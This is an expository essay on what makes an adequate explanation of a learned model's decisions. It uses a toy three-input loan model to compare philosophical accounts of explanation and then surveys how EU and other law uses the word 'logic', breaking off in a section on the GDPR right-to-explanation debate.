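# What counts as an adequate explanation of a learned model's behaviour

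## Learned models and the questions asked about them

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has adjusted using data. Lenders use such models to score applicants, doctors use them to help with diagnosis, and chatbots run on very large ones. Nobody writes rules for a learned model's decisions, so nobody can look up a rule to find out why it refused a loan or labelled a photograph "cat". Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to explain why such a model did what it did.

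Explainability has no commonly agreed definition, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators. American banking regulators take the term to mean how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD takes it to mean that the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), in a technical specification, define it as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. This definition does not specify which behaviour or which audience, and an explanation that suits one behaviour and audience can be useless for another.

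### How a model is trained

A lender's credit committee might decide to approve applicants if they have a clean repayment record and either a steady income or a long history at one address. A programmer writes this rule into a program, which then follows it. Anyone who later wonders why the rule is there can ask the committee.

Training can produce the same behaviour without the line. The model gives each of the three inputs a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are "yes", and approves if the total exceeds 2.5. The weights start at zero, so at first the model refuses everyone. Training uses eight past borrowers, one for each combination of answers. The three who repaid had a clean record and at least one of the other two advantages. When the model refuses a borrower who repaid, the training procedure adds 0.1 to the weight of every input that was "yes" for that borrower, and when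 it approves one who defaulted, the procedure subtracts 0.1 from those weights. After six passes through the eight borrowers, the errors stop. The weight is then 1.6 for a clean record and 1.0 for each of the other two inputs. A borrower with a clean record and a steady income scores 2.6 and is approved, while one with only a clean record scores 1.6 and is refused.

This model sorts applicants exactly as the committee's line would, but it contains only three weights and a threshold. Weights of 1.9, 0.8 and 1.1 would sort all eight borrowers the same way. If someone asks why the first weight is 1.6, the only answer is the arithmetic of the corrections that produced it.

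Real systems are much larger than the toy example above (GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters), but the division of labour is the same. Developers choose the architecture (the general form of the model), the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not typically decide the parameters' final values (Zednik 2019, *Solving the Black Box Problem*). Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast this with rule-based algorithms, whose creators fully determine the predictions. The creators of a learned algorithm specify only how it learns to make them. The toy example uses supervised learning, in which the data include the correct answers (here, "repaid" or "defaulted"). Many of the recent successes come from deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple connected units. They are usually trained by backpropagation,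 which works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, adjusting the weights of the connections.

Developers accept this because they often can't write exact rules themselves. People can tell a cat from a dog, and a good driver from a bad one, without being able to write down how. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that this inability was the reason for turning to machine learning.

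Publishing a model's parameters would not answer every question about it. Developers typically have the values already, and Zednik notes that they are often the first to call for further explanation. One reason is that inputs interact. The philosopher Páez writes in *Axe the X in XAI* that one can consider the effect of each input separately in a linear system, but that in a neural network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others. Even in the toy lender, a steady income changes the decision only for applicants with a clean record and a short stay, turning a refusal into an approval. Networks also often form internal representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to single parameters, so a reader who went through the numbers one by one would miss them. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) grants that the full model together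 with its training data might be a complete explanation of a decision, but adds that no human could comprehend it.

### The running example

One small example is enough to compare very different explanations. Suppose a learned model takes three yes/no inputs, which record whether an applicant has a clean repayment record, a steady income and a long stay at one address. It approves applicants who have a clean record and at least one of the other two. A table with eight rows can show its output for every possible input.

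| Clean record | Steady income | Long stay | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The applicant has a clean record, no steady income and a short stay, which is the fourth row, and the model refuses the loan.

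Nobody has such a table for a real credit model. The rule is shown here only so that readers can check each kind of explanation against it. The example also assumes that the model receives only the three answers, an assumption that is common in the technical literature but not always safe. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) warns that a real system might use information beyond what it openly asks of the user.

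### What may need explaining

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum. For a learned model, Páez distinguishes between explaining a single prediction and explaining the whole function that the trained model computes. "Without a clean record there is no approval" is true of the example model as a whole, but it does not help the applicant, whose record is clean. "No steady income and a short stay" explains this refusal, but someone who heard only that would not learn that the record matters. ISO/IEC use "behaviour" for both single predictions and the whole function, as well as for relationships among several decisions and statistical properties of all the decisions a system makes. One such property is the share of recent movers whom a lender refuses, which cannot be determined from a single refusal.

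Someone who accepts the pattern may still ask how the model came to have it, which is a question about the training history. The pattern reflects borrowers' conduct if the labels in the lender's data record who repaid, but loan officers' habits if the labels record the officers' past decisions. Nobody can tell from the table's eight rows which history produced the pattern. Zednik retells a well-known story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, of a network that learned to separate friendly tanks from enemy ones. Its answers were right, but it was responding to the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. The flaw lay in how somebody had collected the photographs, and a list of correct outputs would not have exposed it.

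The lender's decision also depends on more than the model's output. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes a lender whose model estimates the chance that an applicant will default. Senior employees set the rules that turn the estimate into an offer or a refusal, and the person at the counter passes on the result. If the model gives a risk of 0.794 (a figure from Zednik), even a perfect account of how that number arose would not explain why the lender set its cutoff below 0.794. The running example hides this step because its model outputs "approve" or "refuse" directly, but the lender still chose to adopt those outputs, and someone decided that length of stay should count.

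Some writers think that the duty to explain attaches to the decision rather than the model. Buijsman describes Robbins's argument that we ask people to explain hitting someone but not craving Chinese food, because only the hitting affects others. Likewise, nobody minded that the moves of the Go-playing program AlphaGo were hard to explain. Buijsman finds this much uncontroversial. The argument shifts the demand for explanation towards high-stakes uses but leaves open what an explanation should contain in those cases.

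A person disadvantaged by a decision may want a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is right or permitted, rather than an account of what produced it. Beisbart and Räz argue that the supposed right to an explanation is aimed at justification, but that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about. ISO/IEC similarly distinguish, in narrower terms, a "rationale", which identifies what affected the decision, from a "justification", which is information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. A lender could therefore supply a justification in this technical sense that is unrelated to what happened inside its model.

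### Who is asking

Tomsett and colleagues argue that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and they sort the people involved with it into six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators enter the inputs and read the outputs, and executors make the decisions. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data the system was trained on, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles at once.

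The refused applicant is a decision-subject, who would naturally ask why the refusal happened and what would reverse it. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists question types from earlier interviews with designers at IBM. They include "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would it take to get the other result?) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the result?). Candid answers are not always in the lender's interest. Tomsett and colleagues mention the worry that applicants could game a system they understand too well.

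Developers need explanations that refer to the system's parts or to how it was built, because they want to improve it. ISO/IEC observe that these explanations can be incomprehensible to a loan applicant, for whom it is more useful to identify inputs they can control. The specification adds that an explanation for such a person can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This raises the question of how much faithfulness an explanation can lose before it no longer explains that model.

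An explanation of a single credit refusal is less useful to auditors and regulators. In Zednik's example, they need to know whether a credit model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, which requires looking at many cases or at the model itself. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that they may also demand rigorous documentation that the system complies with legal and ethical standards. Domain experts, according to *GFGE* (2026), ask instead whether a prediction agrees with existing knowledge in their field.

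A scientist may use a model mainly to learn about something else. ISO/IEC give the example of a biologist who finds new causes of known illnesses by analysing health data with an explainable system. Others want to understand the model itself. Beisbart and Räz report that even computer scientists often do not understand why deep networks predict as well as they do.

Zednik sorts these questions using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system does, why it does it, and how. Operators mostly need to know what the model does, including which values to enter, in which format, and which output to pass on. Creators need to know how it works, which means identifying the variables inside the model that turn inputs into outputs. Applicants, executors and examiners ask why, which Zednik takes to be a question about the world outside the model. Answering it means identifying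 the regularity that the model tracks, for instance that people with low incomes have repaid less often. He concludes that for many people who ask about a model, transparency means looking at the environment rather than inside the model.

The scheme is useful, but it seems to oversimplify what the applicant needs. Knowing which regularity a model tracks does not by itself tell a person what to change, and interviews suggest that lay people also want to know a lot about the institution. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people with little or no experience of AI to vote on whether to adopt a system, either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for geriatric care. Participants had half an hour to ask whatever they liked, and a researcher answered aloud. They asked about features, errors and the system's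 "overall logic", a phrase close to the "logic involved" of European data-protection law. But 69 of their questions concerned the context of the system, such as the intention behind it and who was responsible for it, and 89 concerned how people and organisations would use it. One personnel counsellor asked, "What are the options for correction?" Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked how the system worked. The voting task surely pushed people towards questions about adoption, so the counts are a poor guide to what someone would ask after being refused. Still, they make it hard to believe that an explanation of the model alone would satisfy everyone it affects.

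### The explanations on offer

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly need local explanations of credit decisions, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models can be read directly, such as a small decision tree, whose branches a person can follow from question to answer. For the rest, researchers produce a post hoc explanation, which a separate method derives from the finished model. One common method is to build a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original. Páez writes the aim as M(x) ≈ f(x), meaning that for an input x, the surrogate M should give nearly the same output as the model f. In the running example, the rule "approve whenever the record is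 clean" would be a surrogate that agrees with the model on seven of the eight rows but gets the applicant's row wrong.

The same output for the same input nearly always admits more than one explanation, as *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* points out. These are the main candidates:

- A rule restates the model's behaviour as explicit conditions, like the one printed above the table.
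- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, which for this refusal is the lack of a steady income together with the short stay.
- A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output.
- An explanation by examples points to particular cases in the data, such as earlier borrowers who resembled the applicant.
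- A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the output: with a steady income, the applicant would have got the loan.
- A mechanism consists of the parts inside the model, with their roles and connections, that together produce the behaviour.
- The model's own account is the text that a model able to write produces when someone asks it why it gave an answer.

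## Philosophical accounts of explanation applied to learned models

Whether a rule, a set of scores or a mechanism explains the refused loan depends partly on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1940s, mostly with physics and biology in mind, and their accounts differ on what would adequately explain a learned model's behaviour.

### Deduction from laws

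The modern discussion starts with Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological ("nomological" means concerning laws) model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing that it happened from true premises, at least one of which is a law the deduction needs. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that this account applies to neural networks just as it does to anything else in science.

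The toy lender from the previous section illustrates their account. Each input is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The law-like premise is that the model approves an applicant exactly when 1.6 × record + 1.0 × income + 1.0 × stay exceeds 2.5. The particular fact is that the applicant's inputs are 1, 0 and 0. The score is then 1.6, which is below 2.5, so the model refuses. For a large network, the premises would list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the input, and the rule that the model outputs the most probable class.

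Páez objects that weights are not laws. Hempel did not count statements that amount to a finite list of particular facts as laws, and a description of one model's parameters is such a list. The objection seems right about Hempel, but it matters little here. The premise about the toy lender covers everyone who will ever apply, and the deduction works whether or not anyone calls the premise a law.

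The worse problem is that Hempel's account counts some deductions as explanations even though they explain nothing. In the standard counterexample, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. One can deduce the height from the shadow in the same way, but the shadow does not explain the height. The same problem arises in the loan example. Anyone who knows the rule, and knows that the model refused an applicant with a clean record, can deduce that the applicant has no steady income and a short stay. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the refusal is not why the applicant lacks an income.

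An account that treats explanation as deduction also admits irrelevant premises. For example, someone can deduce that a spoonful of salt will dissolve from the premises that all hexed salt dissolves and that this salt is hexed, even though the hex has no effect. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant additions make an explanation worse, but deny that they stop it from being an explanation.

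Hempel added a second model of explanation for cases where the laws give only probabilities. Erasmus and colleagues apply it to a network trained on 41,479 mammograms to grade breast density. The network matched expert assessments across four categories of tissue 77% of the time in testing and 90% in a clinic. Erasmus and colleagues hold that details of the training procedure and the data explain this accuracy. Páez replies that Hempel wanted to explain individual events, and that a good track record gives people a reason to expect a correct answer but does not show how the model reached it.

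### Interventions and mechanisms

In his 2003 account, James Woodward addresses the flagpole example by considering what would happen if someone changed the pole or the shadow. Lengthening the pole would lengthen the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not change the pole. On this account, an explanation shows how the outcome depends on such interventions.

Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention that tests whether X affects Y. The intervention must cause X to take its new value, override whatever else normally fixes X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything that affects Y by another route.

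In the running example, switching "steady income" from no to yes while holding the other two inputs fixed turns the refusal into an approval, so the lack of a steady income helps to explain the refusal. If "clean record" is switched from yes to no, the model still refuses, so the record makes no difference to this decision. Interventions are easy inside a model, because whoever runs it can enter any values, but they are harder in an applicant's life, where changing one input can also change another. For example, a person who takes a job in another town gains a steady income but loses a long stay at one address.

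In mechanistic accounts, an explanation identifies the parts that produce a phenomenon. Wesley Salmon, who proposed an early version, wanted explanations to trace physical processes and the points where they interact, as when two sound waves of opposite phase cancel each other. The later "new mechanists" look for the entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, with no gaps from start to finish, as biologists do when they explain how a protein is made. Erasmus and colleagues count a neural network's nodes and layers as entities and the passing of signals as an activity. An explanation could go down to the computer's circuits, but they would normally stop at the nodes because the classifications don't seem to depend on the hardware.

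A mechanist would accept a diagram of the toy lender showing its three weights, its sum and its threshold. The printed rule would not be enough, because it gives the right outputs without identifying any parts. In a large network, it is much harder to find parts with roles we can understand and to test whether they play those roles.

Páez thinks that talk of signals and neurons is only an analogy. Nodes pass numbers to each other, whereas Salmon's processes carry physical marks. The electricity in the chip is physical, but each run of a program can use different physical elements, so tracing the current would reveal little about the model.

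### Whether a model has causes at all

Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that explanations of a model's outputs are non-causal and resemble explanations in mathematics. In his view, a trained model is a mathematical function, and functions do not cause anything. The model is also software, which he takes to be a specification that many machines can run, so the model is not identical with the electrical events in any one of them.

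He keeps Woodward's account, however. He restates its four conditions without the word "cause" and finds that changes to a model's inputs can meet them. The account then rests on dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input had been. Such claims are strange in pure mathematics, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5, and some philosophers appeal to impossible worlds to make sense of them. But one can usually check such a claim about a model by running it on the other input.

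But without causes the flagpole problem returns, because equations have no direction. One proposed solution is that a change of input determines the output, while a change of output could come from many different inputs. For example, the applicant could have got the loan with an income, a long stay or both. Buijsman finds this inadequate because programs can calculate the single nearest input that would produce a desired output, once somebody has chosen a measure of nearness. His own solution is that software has a built-in order. Every machine that runs the model must read the inputs before it computes the output, and changing the output by hand would not change the inputs.

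This solution reintroduces causes, as Buijsman more or less accepts, because the order of the steps comes from the machines that carry them out. The difficulty is clearer when a machine has a fault. Suppose a memory error changes the toy lender's first weight from 1.6 to 0.6. An applicant with a clean record and a steady income now scores 1.6 instead of the correct 2.6, and the computer refuses the loan. The function that training produced still assigns this applicant an approval, so the refusal is explained by a cause, the memory error, and not by any mathematical fact about that function.

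Buijsman restricts his claim to machines that work properly, so the case does not refute him, but it suggests that his argument suits some questions better than others. It suits the question of why a function turns particular inputs into a refusal, which has a mathematical answer. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them on Tuesday is asking about an event, and the answer involves a machine that could have failed and a lender that chose to use it.

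The mathematical view does better with some general questions. Buijsman cites a theorem about tests that estimate a person's risk of carrying a disease. If the disease is more common in women than in men, any such test must have at least one of three defects: its estimates are systematically skewed for one sex, it gives healthy people of one sex a higher average risk, or it gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk. If an auditor asks why a model that is fair by one measure fails another, the theorem is a good answer, and a causal history of the model would not improve on it.

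### Questions, contrasts and contexts

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) gives the example of asking why Adam ate the apple. If the emphasis falls on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it falls on "apple", a good answer is that there was also pie, but Adam is watching his diet.

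According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, an answer to "why this rather than that?" must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it did not happen. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour who got the loan and has a clean record, a steady income and a short stay. The relevant difference is the income. If the neighbour instead has no steady income but a long stay, the relevant difference is the length of stay. The right answer depends on the neighbour, even though the model and the refusal are the same in both cases.

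Tim Miller's 2019 survey made this idea prominent in AI. Knoks and Raleigh recount in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* that Miller urged XAI researchers to learn from the social sciences how people select and evaluate explanations. Räz takes Miller to suggest that all explanations are contrastive, and disagrees. If a model is simple, a full description of it answers the open question "why this output?" without reference to an alternative. A contrast can also hide what most needs explaining. An applicant who asks "Why did this model refuse me rather than approve me?" takes the model for granted and invites advice on how to change. The applicant might do better to ask why the lender used this model rather than another.

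Contrastive explanations are also easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. Páez points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that we answer "why p rather than q?" with facts, but "what would have brought about q?" with a hypothetical statement. If you were refused a loan that your neighbour got, "Your neighbour has a steady income and you do not" answers the contrastive question, while "With a steady income you would have got the loan" answers the counterfactual one.

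Pragmatic accounts, of which Bas van Fraassen's is the best known, treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question and let the context determine both what the question is and what kind of information is relevant to it. On this view, any of the candidates, from a rule to a similar past case, could explain a refusal to someone. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that if context also decides what counts as relevant, almost anything can be an explanation. Räz takes a sensible middle position, in which the person asking may choose the question but not the facts that answer it. For example, if an applicant asks which nearby inputs would have led to an approval, only facts about where the model's decision boundary lies can answer the question.

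### Every weight and every multiplication

Suppose a patient applies Hempel's account literally and asks for the whole deduction behind her mammogram result. The breast-density network is built on ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images, which has about 11 million weights and performs nearly two billion multiplications on an image of the usual size. The patient receives a complete and correct record of every weight and every multiplication, in order. If she checks one multiplication a second without a break, she will need a little under sixty years to confirm every step from the image to the verdict "dense".

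She has a complete explanation according to the deductive account, but she cannot say which part of the image mattered. She would have to spend another sixty years on the calculation to find out whether a slightly darker image would have given a different result.

Erasmus and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it is, since a deduction with a billion premises is still a deduction and a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. Complexity does destroy understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation. On the accounts of understanding they discuss, someone who understands a thing must have an explanation of it and also meet a further condition, such as "grasping" the explanation. The philosopher Henk de Regt, for example, requires a scientist to be able to see a theory's characteristic consequences without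 exact calculation. The patient can only calculate, and so does not meet this condition.

Their remedy, which they call interpretation, is to replace an explanation with one that is easier to understand. The new explanation can cover fewer cases. Among applicants with clean records, for example, the toy lender's sum and threshold reduce to "approve anyone with a steady income or a long stay", which is short and exactly true. The new explanation can also be an equivalent account in more familiar terms, or one that is only approximately right.

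Räz denies that the full history of an output explains it, because nobody can grasp that history, and an explanation must be graspable as well as grounded in fact. Páez argues that the claim that every network is explainable is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or not, and false if it means a true account that someone could write down. He thinks the second reading is false because many different settings of the weights would perform equally well and nobody can verify which one is in use.

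That last argument does not work against the thought experiment. An outsider who sees only the toy lender's decisions cannot tell which weights it uses, but the lender can read them in the file.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "explanation", since everyone involved agrees that the patient still lacks something she wanted. It is still useful to distinguish explaining something from making it understandable, because the two fail in different ways. Clearer wording will not correct a false answer from a bank, and adding facts to a true but unreadable answer will make it worse.

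Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding by what people can do. Páez takes a similar view. People who understand a system can work out what it would do in other circumstances, and perhaps repair it or game it. Researchers can measure these abilities, so understanding can be tested. In one experiment that Páez describes, 51 business students were faster, more accurate and more confident on credit-scoring problems with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. He warns that the materials were very simple and the participants all alike, so we can conclude little from the result about ordinary borrowers.

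### Whether an explanation has to be true

Making an explanation easier to understand often makes it less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, has argued that explanations of opaque models must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and nobody would need the model any more. Páez accepts that simplified models of a network are never strictly true. Since philosophers have traditionally required explanations to be true, he concludes in *The Pragmatic Turn* that XAI should aim for understanding instead of explanation in that sense, because understanding is compatible with some falsehood. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, but travellers understand the subway system better with it than with an accurate survey. The map must still show the lines, stations and interchanges correctly. Páez borrows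 the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such representations, and whether one is true enough depends on what people want to use it for.

Rudin's argument applies only to surrogate models, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. "The model refuses anyone with no steady income and a short stay, whatever their record" is exactly true of the example model, but it is too incomplete to replace the model. Such statements are much harder to find for a large network, however, and many popular methods rely on surrogates.

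The philosopher Fleisher defends these methods by comparing them with scientific idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do, but the law still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour near one input. According to Sullivan's summary of his case in *SIDEs* (2024), such methods simplify the model, indicate which features make a difference, and concentrate on one causal pattern. Fleisher sees no reason in principle why people could not learn from LIME, just as physicists can learn from a law that is strictly false.

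Knoks and Raleigh sympathise with this defence but identify a gap in it. Physicists and economists choose what to leave out of a simplified model, so they have a reasonable idea of how much the omissions matter. But nobody has an independent account of how a deep network gets from its input to its output, so it is hard to say how a surrogate simplifies the network or when its omissions will matter.

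Sullivan shows why this matters by comparing the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. Physicists can correct the gas law by adding terms for the interactions between particles. They know that these terms are negligible at low pressure and high temperature, and that they need a different law at high pressure. To save computation, RIVM's model treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only five kilometres, and nitrogen from farms as if it spread much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The falsehoods in the gas law make no real difference to its result, but the one in the nitrogen model distorted how much of the pollution came from each source, which is what people wanted to know.

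Sullivan proposes tests to separate the two kinds of distortion, including whether the surrogate gives the same outputs as the model and whether the model's decision stays the same when one removes the features the surrogate ignores. She reports that in one comparison the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. The surrogate "approve whenever the record is clean" agrees with the example model slightly more often than that, yet it gets the refused applicant wrong because it ignores income and length of stay. Agreement on most cases is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is right about any particular case.

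Researchers can partly answer the objection from unknown error by running a model on any input they like and comparing its output with the surrogate's. With three yes/no inputs, they can check all eight combinations. With thirty, there are more than a billion, and a network that takes photographs as input has far too many possible inputs to check, so the surrogate's error on untested inputs remains a guess. It seems reasonable to accept a simplified explanation if someone has measured its error on cases like the one in question and told the recipient about it. Páez and Räz both require openness about limitations, though Räz observes that later users of an idealised explanation often fail to mention that it is idealised. Sullivan adds that the gas law misleads few people because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Loan applicants have no comparable training, so a simplified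 explanation may mislead them more easily.

### Five conditions of adequacy

None of these accounts has won general acceptance, and each would let through some answers that are plainly no good. Together they suggest five conditions for an adequate explanation of a learned model:

- It answers a stated question. The applicant who asks about one neighbour needs to hear about income, and the applicant who asks about the other needs to hear about length of stay, so nobody can judge an answer without knowing the question.
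- It is faithful to the model. What it states is true of that model, or else somebody has measured how far it departs from the truth and found that the departure does not affect the answer.
- Its recipient can grasp it, which means being able to use it (for instance, to predict what the model would do with a different input) without repeating the whole computation.
- It is informative, in that it rules out ways the model might behave that the output alone left open. "The model refused you because your score was too low" is true and easy to grasp, but it tells the applicant almost nothing that the refusal had not. This condition can be made exact by comparing the possibilities that remain before and after the explanation.
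- It serves the purpose for which someone asked. "With a long stay at one address you would have got the loan" is no help to a person who needs the money this month, though it could be just what an auditor needs when checking how the lender treats recent movers.

An explanation cannot always meet all five. Faithfulness and ease of understanding conflict most often. Suppose a larger lender uses a model with thirty inputs. The only exact description of the model is a decision tree with 4,000 branches, but a five-line summary gives the correct reason for 95% of refusals. If the lender sends the summary to 10,000 refused applicants, about 500 of them will receive a false explanation. Sending the tree instead would avoid these errors, but hardly any of the applicants would be able to understand it.

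Adding a list of exceptions to the summary does not help much. Räz points out that a sketch can mislead if it does not disclose how it differs from the full explanation, but disclosing the differences brings back the overload the sketch was meant to avoid. He suggests having an expert guide each person through the differences, which would cost far more than a standard letter. It is cheaper to narrow the question. A single path through the tree, with perhaps a dozen tests on it, gives an exact and readable account of one refusal, but the auditor would learn very little from it about how the lender treats recent movers in general.

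## What law and policy mean by "the logic" of a model

Lenders cannot always choose what they tell a refused applicant. In the European Union, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and legislators elsewhere have borrowed the phrase. The European legislation does not define "logic", which has at least five meanings. The refused applicant in the running example would get a different answer under each. The third answer below uses the toy lender's weights.

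| Meaning of "logic" | Answer to the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Formal inference | The model refuses everyone with no steady income and a short stay. You have no steady income and a short stay. Therefore it refuses you. |
| Decision rule | The model approves applicants who have a clean record and either a steady income or a long stay. |
| Computing procedure | The program added 1.6 for your record and nothing for the other two inputs, found that 1.6 is below 2.5, and refused. |
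| Design rationale | The lender wanted to predict who would default, chose three inputs for the purpose, and trained the model on eight past borrowers. |
| Justification | The only past borrower with the same three answers as you defaulted, and the law allows lenders to consider income and length of stay. |

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. The first answer is valid, but the toy lender multiplies and adds rather than reasoning from premises. A person constructs the inference afterwards from facts about the lender's behaviour.

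In a hand-written program, the decision rule and the computing procedure are nearly the same, because the credit committee's line of code is also the instruction the computer follows. In a trained model, however, different weights can produce the same rule, so someone could know the whole rule and still be wrong about every number in the procedure.

People still choose a trained model's aim, inputs and data, so training leaves the design rationale mostly intact. But every applicant would receive the same rationale, so it explains little about one refusal. A justification can be poor even when the other four answers are true. For example, the toy lender's evidence against the applicant is a single earlier borrower, which is a weak reason for refusal.

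### The word in legislation and guidelines

A French law of 1978 gave people the right to know and contest the "reasoning" behind automated processing when a company or authority used the results against them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned this into a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing of one's data, at least where a significant decision was based only on that processing. The decision rule and the computing procedure fit this wording best. In 1995 an automated credit decision typically came from a points table or a program that somebody had written, so the company could look up both the rule and the procedure. A recital (one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law) added that the right must not harm trade secrets, but that companies could not use trade secrets to justify withholding all information.

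The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" and adds the significance and the envisaged consequences of the processing. The phrase appears in Article 13, which applies when a company collects data from the person concerned, Article 14, which applies when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15, which applies when the person asks. All three refer to the automated decisions in Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can demand human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision.

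The same wording therefore applies both before and after a decision. A company that collects someone's data today cannot explain a refusal that might follow next year, so under Article 13 it can give only the design rationale or a general rule. Someone who invokes Article 15 after a refusal wants that refusal explained. Lawyers argued for years about whether "logic" covers such an explanation, which the wording alone does not settle.

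In the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, "logic" is something that engineers document for the authorities. Annex IV lists what the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, must record. A credit applicant has no right to see this documentation. One item on the list covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. This is mostly design rationale, with some computing procedure. It suits a learned model well, because a provider can supply all of it without knowing why the model refused any particular person.

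Article 86 of the same Act does concern the applicant, but it does not use the word "logic". A person significantly affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer (here, the lender) an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The lender must therefore explain its decision and not just the model's output. Its cutoff is surely a main element, although it is not part of the model. The right applies where the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

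The Act as adopted in 2024 makes Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, including the technical documentation. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but it depends on Chapter III to determine which systems count as high-risk, so the postponement could make the right difficult to use in the meantime.

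Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 is the most specific about loans. Under Article 18(8)(a), a consumer can obtain from the lender a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, including "the logic and risks involved" in the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) notes that member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 20 November 2025. They have to apply those laws from 20 November 2026. The committee was still reporting on the German bill in April 2026.

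"Logic" here most naturally means the decision rule as it applied to one person. The directive also covers more cases than the GDPR, because it applies to any assessment that involves automated processing, including one where a loan officer looks at a score and then decides.

Outside European law, "logic" is used more loosely. The 2019 version of the OECD's non-binding AI principles referred to the factors and the logic that served as the basis for a prediction, recommendation or decision. The 2024 revision calls for plain information, "where feasible and useful", on data sources, "factors, processes and/or logic". Since the drafters listed factors and processes separately, "logic" presumably means whatever connects the two, which is closest to a decision rule, but the "and/or" lets a company leave it out.

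California's privacy statute copies the GDPR's phrase. The state's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, go further. They require that information about the logic enable consumers to understand how the technology processed their personal information to produce an output about them. This information, which can include the parameters behind the output, describes the computing procedure as applied to one person. However, the statute exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many people refused credit by a bank will have to rely on federal credit rules instead. Those rules do not mention logic, but they require the lender to give specific principal reasons for a refusal. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

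### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a machine-learning audience that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished between explaining how a system functions in general, including its criteria and intended consequences, and explaining a specific decision, including how the system weighed a person's data. In their view the GDPR required only the general explanation.

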